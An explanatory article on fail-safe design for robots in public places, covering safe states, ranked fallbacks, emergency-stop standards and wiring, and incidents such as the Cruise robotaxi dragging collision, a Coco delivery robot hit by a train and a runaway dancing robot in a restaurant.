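# Fail-safe design for robots in public space: emergency stops, human oversight and loss of communication

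## The robots, their parts and the idea of failing safely

Engineers call a machine fail-safe when they have designed it so that a foreseeable failure leads to a state with acceptably low risk, known as its safe state. For a robot on wheels, this is usually a standstill, though stopping is not safe everywhere. Fail-safe design developed on railways and in factories, where rails, fences and trained staff limited who could get hurt. It now also has to cover machines that drive along sidewalks, through airports and in city traffic, among people who have no part in their work.

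### The machines

Sidewalk delivery robots carry takeaway meals and groceries over short distances. Roughly 5,000 work in the United States, mostly without incident, according to the analyst Dan Ives in The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first*. One maker, Coco Robotics of California, runs about 1,000 and plans to have 10,000. Its robots are about the size of a suitcase, travel at around 8 km/h and hold up to eight extra-large pizzas, according to HuffPost Greece's *Διανομή φαγητού με... ρομπότ στο Λος Άντζελες*. *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics* (Browning, 2026) reports that the food platform Deliveroo is starting to use them in London's Canary Wharf in October 2026, with five more British towns and cities to follow.

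Robots in public space do other jobs besides delivery. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the term "public-area mobile robot" for wheeled or legged machines that travel along shared pathways without visible human help. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a technical report that opens a planned series on such robots, lists sweeping, washing, snow removal, rubbish collection, repair, inspection and surveillance among their tasks. Pathways include indoor corridors, so the term covers a floor cleaner in an airport terminal as well as a robot that sweeps streets or patrols a shopping mall. Because the term includes legged machines, it also covers four-legged inspection robots, and humanoids in shops or hotels if they walk where the customers walk. A humanoid that works behind a counter would presumably fall outside it.

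Driverless taxis travel on the road. They are far heavier and faster than sidewalk robots, they carry passengers, and the rules for them are much more developed. A driverless taxi does all of the driving, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather for which its maker designed it. ISO excludes flying drones from its scope, but they show why the rule "when in doubt, stop" only suits machines on the ground, since a drone that switches off its motors falls on anyone underneath.

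### The parts on which stopping depends

When a child steps out of a doorway in front of a delivery robot, the robot's cameras, ultrasonic sensors or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect an obstacle. Many times a second, planning software uses the sensor readings to map the free space ahead and choose a path and speed. A motor controller, the electronics between the computer and the wheels, turns the requested speed into electric current. The motors then resist the wheels' rotation, sometimes with the help of a mechanical brake, and the robot slows down. A battery powers the whole system.

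A fault anywhere in the chain from sensors to motors can prevent the robot from stopping, and some faults are much easier to detect than others. If a camera dies or the planning software crashes, its output ceases, which other electronics can detect. Faults that leave the output looking normal are harder to catch. A camera with mud on its lens may keep sending a plausible picture with a child missing from it, and software that misclassifies the child as a shadow will send well-formed commands to drive on. If commands cease and the motor controller holds the last one, the wheels keep turning, so designers add a timer that stops the motors when no new command arrives. A battery failure is worse in one respect, because it can disable the sensors, computer, radio and motor braking together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that disables several supposedly independent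 safeguards, or many robots, at once.

A safety function is a function whose failure raises the risk of injury. Stopping when a person is too close is a safety function, but finding the quickest way to the restaurant is not. Nobody can check every possible output of a large body of planning software, so builders can give the safety functions to a safety controller, a small and separately checked controller that can override the main software.

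In Intertek's *How Autonomous Robots are Safely Operating in Everyday Public Spaces* (2026), James Lynskey, a consultant at the testing company, describes a cleaning robot he watched at Zurich Airport. He saw several emergency stop functions on it that anyone nearby could use. After an internal fault, such as a failed sensor or losing track of its position, he expects such a robot to stop and stay stopped until it is safe to resume. His account is good evidence of what specialists expect, but it is weak evidence of how reliably this robot does it, because he saw it on his way home from a holiday and did not test it, and his employer sells safety assessments.

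The remaining parts are not on the robot. A radio link, usually over a mobile phone network, connects the robot to a cloud service, which is software in a data centre that may send orders, maps and updates. The cloud service is backed by remote staff. Ali Kashani, chief executive of the delivery-robot maker Serve Robotics, told Korosec in *Serve Robotics launches new business to become the AWS for robots* that robots generally need such a connection to collect data or for "exception handling", which means dealing with cases that the onboard software cannot resolve. A remote assistant responds to the robot's requests for help or suggests a route, while the robot keeps control of its motion. A remote driver steers and brakes the robot directly. ISO calls both "teleoperators". It insists that robots have no agency, and that any agency people see in them belongs to the teleoperators and to the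 fleet company, the organisation that runs the robots and answers for them.

Urgent stops have to work with the parts on board the robot. A stop command sent over the radio link cannot reach the robot when the link is down, and a person in another city has no time to react when a child appears in a doorway. Relying on distant parts also adds another weakness, because a cloud service that fails for one robot may fail for all of them, and the whole fleet can stop in the same minute.

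### What the railways worked out

The classic fail-safe device is the railway air brake, but George Westinghouse's first version, of 1869, was not fail-safe. A compressor on the locomotive pushed air down a pipe to a cylinder on each car, and the pressure forced the brake shoes against the wheels. Braking increased with air pressure, so a burst hose left the train without air brakes.

In the early 1870s Westinghouse reversed the relation between pipe pressure and braking, so that a loss of pressure applied the brakes. He gave every car its own reservoir of compressed air and a "triple valve" that responds to the difference in pressure between the train pipe and the reservoir. At full pipe pressure the valve keeps the brakes off and the reservoir topped up. When the pipe pressure falls, the valve lets air from the reservoir into the brake cylinder and the brakes go on. The driver brakes by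 letting air out of the pipe, and a split hose has the same effect. *#273 Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake*, a commemorative page from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes a built-in safeguard that halts the entire train if air escapes or cars separate. According to ASME's longer account, people considered the system fail-safe because it responded this way to any failure of the pipe.

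A fail-safe brake needs energy to stay released, so it engages when energy is lost, as happens in most failures. A robot maker can build one with a spring and an electromagnet. Current through the magnet holds the brake open against the spring, and when the current stops for any reason, the spring closes the brake. Motor braking does not fail safely in this way because it needs a working controller.

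A train disaster in Quebec shows that a fail-safe design may not cover every kind of failure. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes. Seven hand brakes and the locomotives' air brakes held it. These locomotive brakes, called independent brakes, work in the older, direct way, with air pressing the shoes on. After the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut it down, which stopped the compressor. The air began to leak away at about one pound per square inch a minute. A drop in pipe pressure should have set off the automatic brakes on every car, but this drop was too slow, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. Shortly before one in the morning, the train rolled away. It reached 65 miles an hour and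 derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died.

According to the figures in the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014), the train began to move when its total braking force had fallen to about 146,000 pounds. The leaking independent brakes still supplied 97,400 pounds of that, so the hand brakes were contributing only about a third. The engineer had tested the hand brakes with the air brakes on, so the test could not reveal the shortfall. A safety control on the lead locomotive could have applied the brakes when the firefighters opened the electrical breakers, but nobody had wired it to do so. Westinghouse's brake was fail-safe against a burst hose but not against a slow leak. Calling a system fail-safe therefore conveys little without a list of the failures it covers.

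The dead-man handle extends the idea to the driver, who has to keep a handle or pedal pressed for the train to run. Letting go cuts the power and applies the brakes. On 31 January 2003, the driver of a passenger train very probably became incapacitated shortly after leaving Waterfall, south of Sydney. The train accelerated under full power and overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h, killing him and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found that the railway's two defences against an incapacitated driver, the dead-man system and the guard, both failed to intervene.

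The weight of a slumped body can hold down a basic dead-man pedal, so many modern trains add a vigilance device, which sounds a buzzer every minute or so and brakes the train unless the driver responds. Each response shows that the driver is awake, which steady pressure on the pedal cannot do. Engineers apply the same reasoning to radio links by having the other end send the robot a short message at fixed intervals to show that it is still working.

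### Fail-safe, fail-operational, fail-secure

Some systems cannot safely stop as soon as a fault occurs. An aircraft needs its controls until it has landed, so its builders make them fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault. One way is to install three identical units and compare their outputs. If one disagrees, the other two outvote it. After a second fault, the comparison can still reveal a disagreement but not which unit is wrong, so the system switches itself off. Fail-operational design gives a system more time to reach a safe state, but it requires duplicate or triplicate hardware.

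Fail-secure is a term from locks and access control. A fail-secure lock stays locked after a fault.

These aims can conflict, as they do in an office door with an electric lock. When the power fails, the lock should release if the cause is a fire, because the people inside must get out, but it should hold if a thief has cut the cable. No current reaches the lock in either case, so no choice of lock can be right for both. A fail-safe lock releases and lets the thief in, while a fail-secure lock keeps him out but traps the staff in a fire if it is the only means of opening the door.

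The usual solution is to make the door work differently from each side. Without power, it stays locked from the outside, and a mechanical handle still opens it from the inside. This works well, but firefighters outside need a key or an axe, and a thief who breaks a pane beside the door can reach through to the handle.

Customers unlock the lid of a Coco delivery robot with their phones. If the electronics fail, the lid should stay locked (fail-secure) and the wheels should stop (fail-safe). A driverless taxi at speed needs steering and brakes that keep working after a first fault for long enough to bring it to a stable stop, which road engineers call a minimal risk condition. It also needs doors that passengers can still open from inside. The three terms describe individual functions, so a company that says its robot "is fail-safe" has not specified which function or which fault it means.

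### Why a street is harder than a factory

Automated vehicles have worked in factories since the 1950s, at first by following magnets in the floor. Factory safety relies heavily on physical separation and training. People stay out of the guarded area, or know how the machine behaves and where its stop button is. ISO describes robots in public areas as the first mobile machines to move, with no attendant beside them, among bystanders who are "inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected and untrained". An operator who watches through a camera from beyond line of sight does not count as an attendant.

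Each of those adjectives means losing a protection that a factory engineer could assume. Children run, travellers look at their phones, and someone who has never seen the robot before cannot be expected to know what its flashing light means. HuffPost Greece reported that some residents of Los Angeles complain that the robots make sidewalks harder to use, particularly for people in wheelchairs. A wheelchair user may not be able to get off the kerb to go round one. A factory designer also would not normally plan for sabotage by strangers or for ambulances needing to get past, but the Business Times describes passers-by kicking and toppling delivery robots, which cannot stand up again by themselves, as well as robots that have blocked ambulances and collided with trucks and trains.

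A factory owner can install the wireless network, measure its coverage and decide who else may use it, but a fleet company on the street generally buys service from a phone operator and shares the network with the operator's other customers. Kashani told Korosec about having to manage "really unreliable networks". He was announcing a product meant to solve that problem, so he had a reason to stress it, but his company also runs its own robots over such networks every day. Coco's robots often lose the satellite positioning signal between tall buildings, and the company supplements it with software that recognises places from camera images.

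### An example robot

The numerical examples use a made-up robot, not any company's product. It weighs 50 kg with its load, travels at 1.5 metres per second (5.4 km/h, a brisk walk), brakes at 2 metres per second squared and communicates over a mobile phone network.

From full speed, the example robot takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 seconds to stop. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate, or 2.25 ÷ 4, which is about 0.56 metres. Its kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, or about 56 joules. The same 50 kg would gain that much energy in a fall of 11 centimetres, and it is enough to knock over a small child. At 8 km/h, the speed of Coco's robots, the example robot would be moving about 50% faster but would need about 1.2 metres to stop with the same brakes, more than twice the distance.

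These distances are measured from the moment the brakes start to act. Before that, the example robot travels 15 centimetres for every tenth of a second that its sensors, software or radio link take to respond. A one-second delay adds 1.5 metres, nearly three times the braking distance.

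## When standing still is safe and when it is not

A robot's safe state usually requires more than not moving. Its brakes must hold on a slope without power, and the air brakes of the train at Lac-Mégantic did not. People must be able to see the robot. Where it stops matters most. A delivery robot with a dead camera may be safe beside a wall but dangerous five metres further on, in the middle of a crossing.

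### What "minimal risk condition" means

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from J3016, the standard vocabulary of automated driving published by the engineering association SAE International. J3016 defines it as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or the automated driving system brings a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

The definition sets no limit on the risk that remains. A car that has lost its steering and stopped in a live traffic lane can be in a minimal risk condition. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, criticises the term in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), pointing out that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense and that SAE disclaims any safety scope for J3016.

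Lawmakers use the term in slightly different ways. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, regulates the manoeuvre rather than the final condition. If the driver ignores a request to take over or the car develops a severe fault, the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre" that brings it to a standstill with its hazard lights on. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles follow SAE closely and refer to a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Germany's road traffic act also requires the vehicle to stop in the safest place it can reach.

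J3016 covers vehicles on roads, so the maker of a sidewalk robot has to work out the safe state for itself. Makers usually start from the rule that a robot should stop when in doubt.

### The argument for stopping

The rule rests on three premises:

1. Harm comes from the robot's motion.
2. People can avoid a stopped robot.
3. Stopping needs no understanding of the scene.

If all three are true, a robot that has lost track of its surroundings should brake, because braking removes the danger and does not depend on whatever has failed. On an ordinary sidewalk, they are nearly true. The example robot has 56 joules of kinetic energy at full speed and none at rest, most pedestrians can walk around it, and its brakes work even if every camera has failed. The rule is also easy to test. It is harder to apply in places where someone else is moving or needs to move.

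Stopping protects people when the danger comes from the robot's own motion. A robot that stops halfway over a road crossing is still a danger, because a driver may hit it, or swerve to miss it and hit someone else. Stopping can also cause harm without a collision. Delivery robots have blocked ambulances, the Business Times reported, and a patient can die because of a delay. The crew has to lift or drive round a stopped robot that could have rolled out of the way in two seconds. The problem is larger when a whole fleet stops at once, as happened in San Francisco and Wuhan.

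Whether people can avoid a stopped robot depends on who they are and how much time and room they have. A kerb ramp is often the only way for a wheelchair user to leave the road. If the ramp is 1.2 metres wide and a robot half a metre wide stops on it, at most 0.7 metres remain, which is too narrow for most wheelchairs. The wheelchair user is then stuck in traffic, even though the robot has hurt nobody. *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that proposed rules there would restrict idling as well as speed.

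Drivers can steer round a robot only if they notice it early enough. The engineering firm Exponent cites research in which drivers took roughly two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. The figure appears in Exponent's analysis of a driverless-taxi collision, which the taxi company Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. At 25 miles an hour, a car covers 22 to 34 metres in that time, before the brakes start to act. A dark robot the size of a suitcase may not be visible from that far away.

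**Stopping needs less understanding of the scene than any other manoeuvre.** A robot can apply its brakes without any understanding, but it may need some to brake safely. In August 2024 Cruise recalled the software of 1,194 vehicles because it could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. According to the recall summary, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), this increased the risk of a crash. Sudden braking is less dangerous for a robot at walking pace, although a jogger or a child on a scooter can still run into it.

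### A robot on the railway

At about 8 p.m. on 15 January 2026, a passenger train destroyed a Coco delivery robot that was standing on a railway crossing in Miami. Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision, said the robot had been stuck for about 15 minutes and that a nearby Uber Eats driver had contacted Coco to report its position only minutes before the train arrived, according to Fox Business' *SEE IT*. Coco confirmed the collision and blamed "a rare hardware failure while crossing railroad tracks". In a letter asking the National Transportation Safety Board for information, Congressman Patronis (2026) mentions no reported injuries but warns that a similar collision could be far more severe.

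Local 10's *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (2026) describes a robot destroyed in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday. This is probably the Miami collision with the wrong place and day, since the story appeared the day after it, but it could be a second collision.

A train cannot steer around an obstacle. It may need more than a kilometre to stop even with emergency braking, according to The Straits Times' *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train*. Designers therefore cannot assume that traffic will avoid a robot stopped on a railway track, which is one of the worst places for it to stop as a precaution.

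The case is weaker evidence for the opposite rule, "keep moving until clear", because Coco did not name the part that failed. If a motor or the battery failed, the robot could not have driven off the tracks whatever its software commanded. A fail-safe brake might have made things worse, because its spring would also hold the wheels when a bystander tried to push the robot clear. A robot with this kind of brake needs a release that people can work by hand, or has to be light enough to drag.

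Coco also said that "human safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time. If Dapelo's estimate of 15 minutes is right, either the staff did not notice the stranded robot or they noticed and could not get it moved. Calling the railway, rather than the fleet company, can stop a train, and signs at American crossings give an emergency number for this purpose.

### The Cruise collision

The Miami incident shows that standing still can be dangerous. The best-documented argument for standing still comes from a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, in which a driverless Cruise taxi stopped on top of a woman and then drove on. Exponent, which Cruise had hired, reconstructed the collision from the car's cameras and data.

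At about 9.29 p.m., the taxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars accelerated across the junction. A woman stepped onto the crossing on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h without braking. The taxi's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would obstruct the taxi.

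The impact threw the woman into the taxi's lane. When she landed, the taxi was about 6.5 metres from the point where it would hit her. By then the software was classifying her as a pedestrian only intermittently. It braked because an unidentified object was in the road, but it started a quarter of a second before contact, so the taxi was still travelling at 30 km/h when its bumper struck her. The left front wheel ran over her, and the taxi came to rest 1.78 seconds after hitting her.

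The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. After a collision, the software could order an emergency stop, in which the car stays where it is, or a pull-over to the outermost lane, away from moving traffic. The choice depended partly on where the impact was. The woman lay so close to the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidars, which detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software located her at the side of the car instead of in front of it, so it classified the collision as a side impact, which called for a milder response, and ordered the pull-over.

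A second error allowed the car to move. It was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

The taxi drove about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, with the woman underneath. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The manoeuvre ended because her body resisted the car's movement. One wheel slipped and no longer turned in step with the others, which the software detected as a loss of driving ability, triggering a stop. The taxi came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres, and a tyre ended up on at least one of her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

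Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. A system that goes to a safe state when a part fails would not have helped, because apart from the map error, the car behaved as Cruise had built it to.

Exponent doubted that the taxi could have avoided the first impact. Koopman replies that, by Exponent's own figures, the taxi would have avoided contact if it had braked the instant the woman landed in the lane, though this would have left the software no time to react. They agree about the dragging. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

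Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for Cruise's remote assistants, who connected within five seconds and found it already pulling over. He suspects the car pulled over so quickly because Cruise was under heavy criticism for taxis that had stopped and blocked traffic, but he offers no direct evidence of this. If he is right, Cruise's fear of leaving cars stopped in the road contributed to the worst injury in the company's history.

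California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In its order, the regulator said that the pull-over increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it (California DMV, 2023). It also accused Cruise of failing to disclose the manoeuvre at a meeting the day after the collision. Lawyers hired by Cruise concluded later that its staff had played, or tried to play, the full video over a poor connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

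In November Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the defect could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, and with the new software the car would have stayed where it was. An earlier version of the filing, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 taxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, that would mean between about one such collision every two years and nearly five a year. The estimate came from Cruise's own simulations and driving records, and the fleet had driven only a little over five million miles.

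The collision strongly supports the premise that harm comes from motion, at least once a person may be under the vehicle. Standing still was not harmless either, because a tyre was on the woman's leg. But the software could not tell which way to move, and when the emergency crew arrived, they asked Cruise to keep the car in place while they freed her.

### Ranked fallbacks

Instead of a single rule, designers can give a robot a ranked list of responses and have it use the best one that its remaining parts can support. Cruise had such a list for faults, with five "degraded states", which Exponent reproduces:

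- With a harmless fault, the car carried on until the end of its shift.
- With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it finished its trip under tighter limits and returned to base.
- With a fault that threatened its ability to drive, it pulled over at the side of the road.
- If part of the main driving system failed, a secondary system slowed the car gradually and steered it away from places such as junctions.
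- If the main system failed completely, the car braked quickly in its lane.

The less the car could still do, the simpler the response. This order is weak because it depends on the car's condition and not on conditions in the street. Nothing in the car had broken when it began to pull over on 2 October, so it was in none of these states.

A sidewalk robot needs a shorter list, and each entry calls for different information.

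| Fallback | What the robot must still be able to sense | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and continue | Obstacles ahead, its own speed | The fault gets worse, or the robot spends longer in the road |
| Clear the crossing | Its position, traffic from both sides, free space at the far kerb | It drives into the path of a car, or into a person |
| Pull aside | Free space beside it, kerb edges, people close to its body | It tips off the kerb, blocks a ramp or hits someone in a blind spot |
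| Stop in place | Almost nothing | It stays on the tracks, on the ramp or in traffic |

Slowing down is usually harmless on a sidewalk. At half speed, the example robot needs 14 centimetres to stop instead of 56. On a road 10 metres wide, however, half speed also doubles the crossing time, from under 7 seconds to more than 13. From the halfway point, the robot can clear the crossing in 3.3 seconds at full speed if it can see well enough. A robot that has lost only its radio link may be able to do this safely, but one that has just lost its cameras cannot, even though finishing at full speed is the fallback it most needs.

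One way to choose between moving and staying still is to compare the expected harm of each. Let p be the chance that moving injures someone and M the severity of that injury, and let q and S be the chance and severity of injury if the robot stays still. Moving is the better choice only when p × M is smaller than q × S.

The answer is often clear even though nobody can measure these quantities precisely. On a railway, q grows with every minute the robot stays. The robot can also keep M small by moving slowly. At 0.5 metres per second, the example robot has about 6 joules of kinetic energy, a ninth of its full-speed value. It should therefore leave the tracks even if its sensors are poor, provided that it stops on contact. Just after a collision with a pedestrian, p is high because the person is probably still close by, and M may be a death. A car standing in a city street with its hazard lights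 on is a much smaller danger.

### When the fallback is the hazard

The main objection to a longer list of responses is that each manoeuvre can go wrong and needs its own sensing and tests. A robot that works in ten kinds of place has ten combinations to test if it has one response, and forty if it has four. The software that selects the response also needs testing, and this is what failed in the Cruise case. The car pulled over much as Cruise had designed it to, but the software chose that manoeuvre because it had located the woman incorrectly.

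The objection is a good reason to keep the list short, but it does not justify a rule of always stopping, because simpler software does not make the tracks or the crossing less dangerous. Designers can reduce the need for fallbacks by having the robot check itself before it enters such a place. It should not start to cross unless its battery, motors and sensors are working and there is room for it on the other side. Drivers follow the same rule at level crossings. The check would not catch a part that breaks during the crossing, which is what happened in Miami, according to Coco.

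The fleet company can also mark tracks, crossings and kerb ramps on a map in advance as places where the robot must not stop by choice. The robot then needs only its position, and does not have to interpret the scene during a failure. But any error in the map affects every decision based on it, as the mislabelled lane edge did. Between tall buildings, where satellite positioning is unreliable, a position error of a few metres is enough to confuse the tracks with the sidewalk beside them.

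Koopman's narrower lesson from the Cruise collision is that, after contact with a person, the vehicle should not move until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, is beyond doubt. This seems right for robots of every size. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for remote confirmation among the measures that could have prevented the dragging. A robot that waits blocks a lane or sidewalk until confirmation arrives, which takes longer if the link is down.

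If a robot knocks someone down on a railway crossing, neither staying nor moving is safe. Staying leaves them both in the path of the next train, and moving may drag the person. The fleet company's staff have to phone the railway at once, before they have worked out where the person is lying, because the train may need a kilometre to stop.

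## Emergency stops, protective stops and kill switches

A robot can choose the wrong fallback, as the Cruise taxi did when it pulled over, so people also need a way to stop it. An emergency stop is triggered by a person, overrides all other functions and holds until someone resets it by hand. A protective stop is triggered by the robot's own safety system, and the robot may resume by itself afterwards. "Kill switch" is the everyday name for any means of disabling a robot, on the machine or remotely. The standards do not define the term, so the name alone does not establish what a switch does.

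| | Emergency stop | Protective stop | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what triggers it | A person, with one action | The robot's safety system, for example when someone is too close | Whoever has access to it, perhaps from another city |
| What it overrides | All other functions, in every operating mode | The motion that endangers someone | Depends on the product |
| How it ends | Someone releases the button by hand, then gives a separate start command | The robot may resume when it is safe, unless its risk assessment calls for a manual reset | Depends on the product |

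ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015), sets the rules for emergency stops. The stop must be available at all times, and no start command may take effect on anything it has stopped until the stop is reset. A person must reset it by releasing the button that triggered it, and the release must not set the machine moving. Manual reset and a button that latches mechanically have been compulsory since the second edition (ISO, 2006). If someone stops a robot to pull a scarf out of its wheel, these requirements prevent a colleague in the control centre from restarting it remotely.

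The emergency stop has priority, but it must not impair other protective functions. ISO gives the release of trapped people and fire suppression as examples. ISO also classes the emergency stop as a "complementary" measure that cannot replace other safeguards, so a maker cannot use it as a reason to leave out obstacle detection.

Protective stops have looser rules than emergency stops. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page in ABB's manual for one of its industrial robot controllers, describes protective inputs wired to sensors that detect people. One of these inputs works only in automatic mode, whereas an emergency stop has to work in every mode. A forum post, *Manual reset function*, appears to quote the rule on restarting from ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems. Under that rule, the machine must stay stopped until it is safe to restart, but it needs a manual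 reset only if the risk assessment requires one. A delivery robot could hardly work if every protective stop needed a manual reset, because an employee would have to visit it each time a pedestrian stepped in front of it.

The standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics*, also lists a "normal stop" for ending work when nothing is wrong. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, one purpose of the normal stop is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. The standard excludes service robots that the public can reach, but the same misuse could occur with them. If shop staff switched off a cleaning robot every evening with its emergency stop button, they would soon stop seeing a pressed button as a sign of trouble.

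### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. The motor maker JVL reproduces the definitions in a manual:

- **Category 0** removes power from the motors immediately. The standard calls this an uncontrolled stop.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine brings itself to a stop, then removes it.
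- **Category 2** is a controlled stop after which the power stays on.

The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories, according to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*. According to the IEC standard, as quoted by JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. Category 2 is unsuitable because it leaves the motor powered, so the motor can start again after a software fault. Category 2 does suit a protective stop, where the robot waits for a pedestrian to pass and then drives on.

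A wheeled robot keeps rolling after its motors lose power. If the example robot could brake only with its motors, and rolling resistance slowed it by 0.2 metres per second squared, it would coast 5.6 metres after a category 0 stop, ten times its normal stopping distance. A wheeled robot with a category 0 stop therefore needs a spring-applied brake.

A category 1 stop is gentler and uses the motors to brake, but it depends on a timer. ABB's controller removes the power after about one second. That is long enough on level ground, where the example robot stops in 0.75 seconds. On a downhill ramp with a slope of one in ten, gravity cancels about half of the robot's braking. If the motors are already braking as hard as they can, the robot is still moving at about 0.5 metres per second when the power goes off, and without a spring brake it would speed up again.

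### From the button to the wheel

Emergency stop equipment has an input, a processing stage and an output. On a wheeled robot with a category 1 stop, these could work as follows:

1. Someone presses the red button, which latches. The movement forces apart two pairs of electrical contacts. The contacts are "normally closed", meaning that they carry current as long as nobody presses the button.
2. Each pair sits in its own channel, a loop of wire that runs from the safety controller through the button and back. The current stops in both loops.
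3. The safety controller cross-checks the channels. If both open within a fraction of a second, it registers a valid press. If only one opens, it stops the robot anyway and blocks the reset until someone has repaired the fault.
4. The safety controller orders the motor controller to brake and starts a timer. When the time is up, it activates "safe torque off", a function that blocks the electrical pulses a motor needs to produce a turning force.
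5. It also cuts the current to the electromagnet of the brake, and the spring clamps the wheels.

If the main software has crashed and does not respond to the brake command, steps 4 and 5 still happen, but later and less smoothly. For a category 0 stop, the safety controller skips the braking phase and goes straight to safe torque off.

The robot's wiring is still live after an emergency stop. Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function* distinguishes an emergency stop from "emergency off", which disconnects the electrical supply to protect people from shocks. The battery of a crushed delivery robot may therefore still endanger a firefighter, even if the red button has been pressed.

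With normally closed contacts, a broken wire stops the robot because the safety controller cannot distinguish it from a pressed button. The stop is a nuisance, but it reveals the fault. A normally open button works like a doorbell, completing a circuit when someone presses it. If its wire breaks, the robot keeps driving, and the fault goes unnoticed until someone needs the button and it fails to stop the robot.

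If a crushed cable presses together the two wires of a loop with normally closed contacts, current bypasses the button and pressing it has no effect on that loop. The button can still stop the robot through the second channel.

| Fault | Normally open, one channel | Normally closed, one channel | Normally closed, two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wire breaks | The button is dead and nobody knows | The robot stops | The robot stops and cannot restart until someone repairs it |
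| A crushed cable joins the two wires of a loop | The robot stops | The button is dead and nobody knows | At the next press, the other channel stops the robot and the mismatch reveals the fault |

Two channels do not help against a fault that disables both. If a kick breaks the contact block off the back of the button, the red cap may still move while both pairs of contacts stay closed. Some makers add another contact that opens when the block comes loose. A fleet company can also find the fault by pressing every button regularly, which takes little extra work if the robots return to a depot each night.

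### Wireless buttons

A technician who walks behind a robot during trials may carry a stop button that works by radio. IEC 62745, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers cableless control of machinery, including such equipment.

A wired emergency stop with a normally closed contact stops the robot when the current is interrupted. A wireless handset can work the same way by continually sending a message that the button has not been pressed, with the robot stopping when the messages cease. The robot then stops whether someone presses the button, the battery runs out or the handset is dropped. If the handset sent a message only when someone pressed the button, interference could block it, just as a broken wire can keep a doorbell from ringing.

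The robot depends on the continual stream from the handset, so it may stop in the middle of a crossing if the technician turns a corner. As with the link to the control centre, designers have to decide how long the robot should tolerate a loss of signal. A handset is therefore practical when an employee stays close to the robot, but less so for a robot that makes deliveries alone.

Unlike a wired stop button, a wireless one can look usable when it isn't, because a handset that is switched off or paired with a different robot has the same red button as a working one. Makers can reduce this risk with a button that lights up red only while the link is active. Resetting is also harder, because the person holding the handset may not be able to see whether anyone is touching the robot. ISO covers resets from cableless stations in a separate clause.

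A stop command in a phone app is a much weaker safeguard. The user has to unlock the phone, open the app, find the robot and find the command. The phone may also have lost its connection or be in someone else's pocket.

### The dancing robot in Cupertino

In early 2026, a humanoid robot knocked plates and chopsticks off a table while dancing in a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* confirms the location and describes a video of the robot swinging its arms and kicking its legs. One employee grabbed it from behind while searching for the controls in a phone app. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) reports that two more employees joined her and all three had to duck to avoid its arms. The American Bazaar reported that they eventually pulled it away by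 a strap on its neck.

Accounts of the cause differ, though they could both be true. An employee told The Mercury News that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance, Ngo reports. Haidilao denied that the robot had malfunctioned and said that staff had moved it closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, according to Min (2026), in *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying*. The employee said that the only consequence was some spilled sauce. But an AI incident database entry, OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026), lists burns and blows among the risks, and diners in a hot pot restaurant cook at the table in pots of boiling broth.

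Haidilao's denial has limited bearing on the need for an emergency stop. ISO defines an emergency situation as one that people urgently need to end, and notes that it can arise while the machine is operating normally. A robot that performs its dance correctly in the wrong place needs an emergency stop as much as a broken one does, and software that monitors it for faults would find none.

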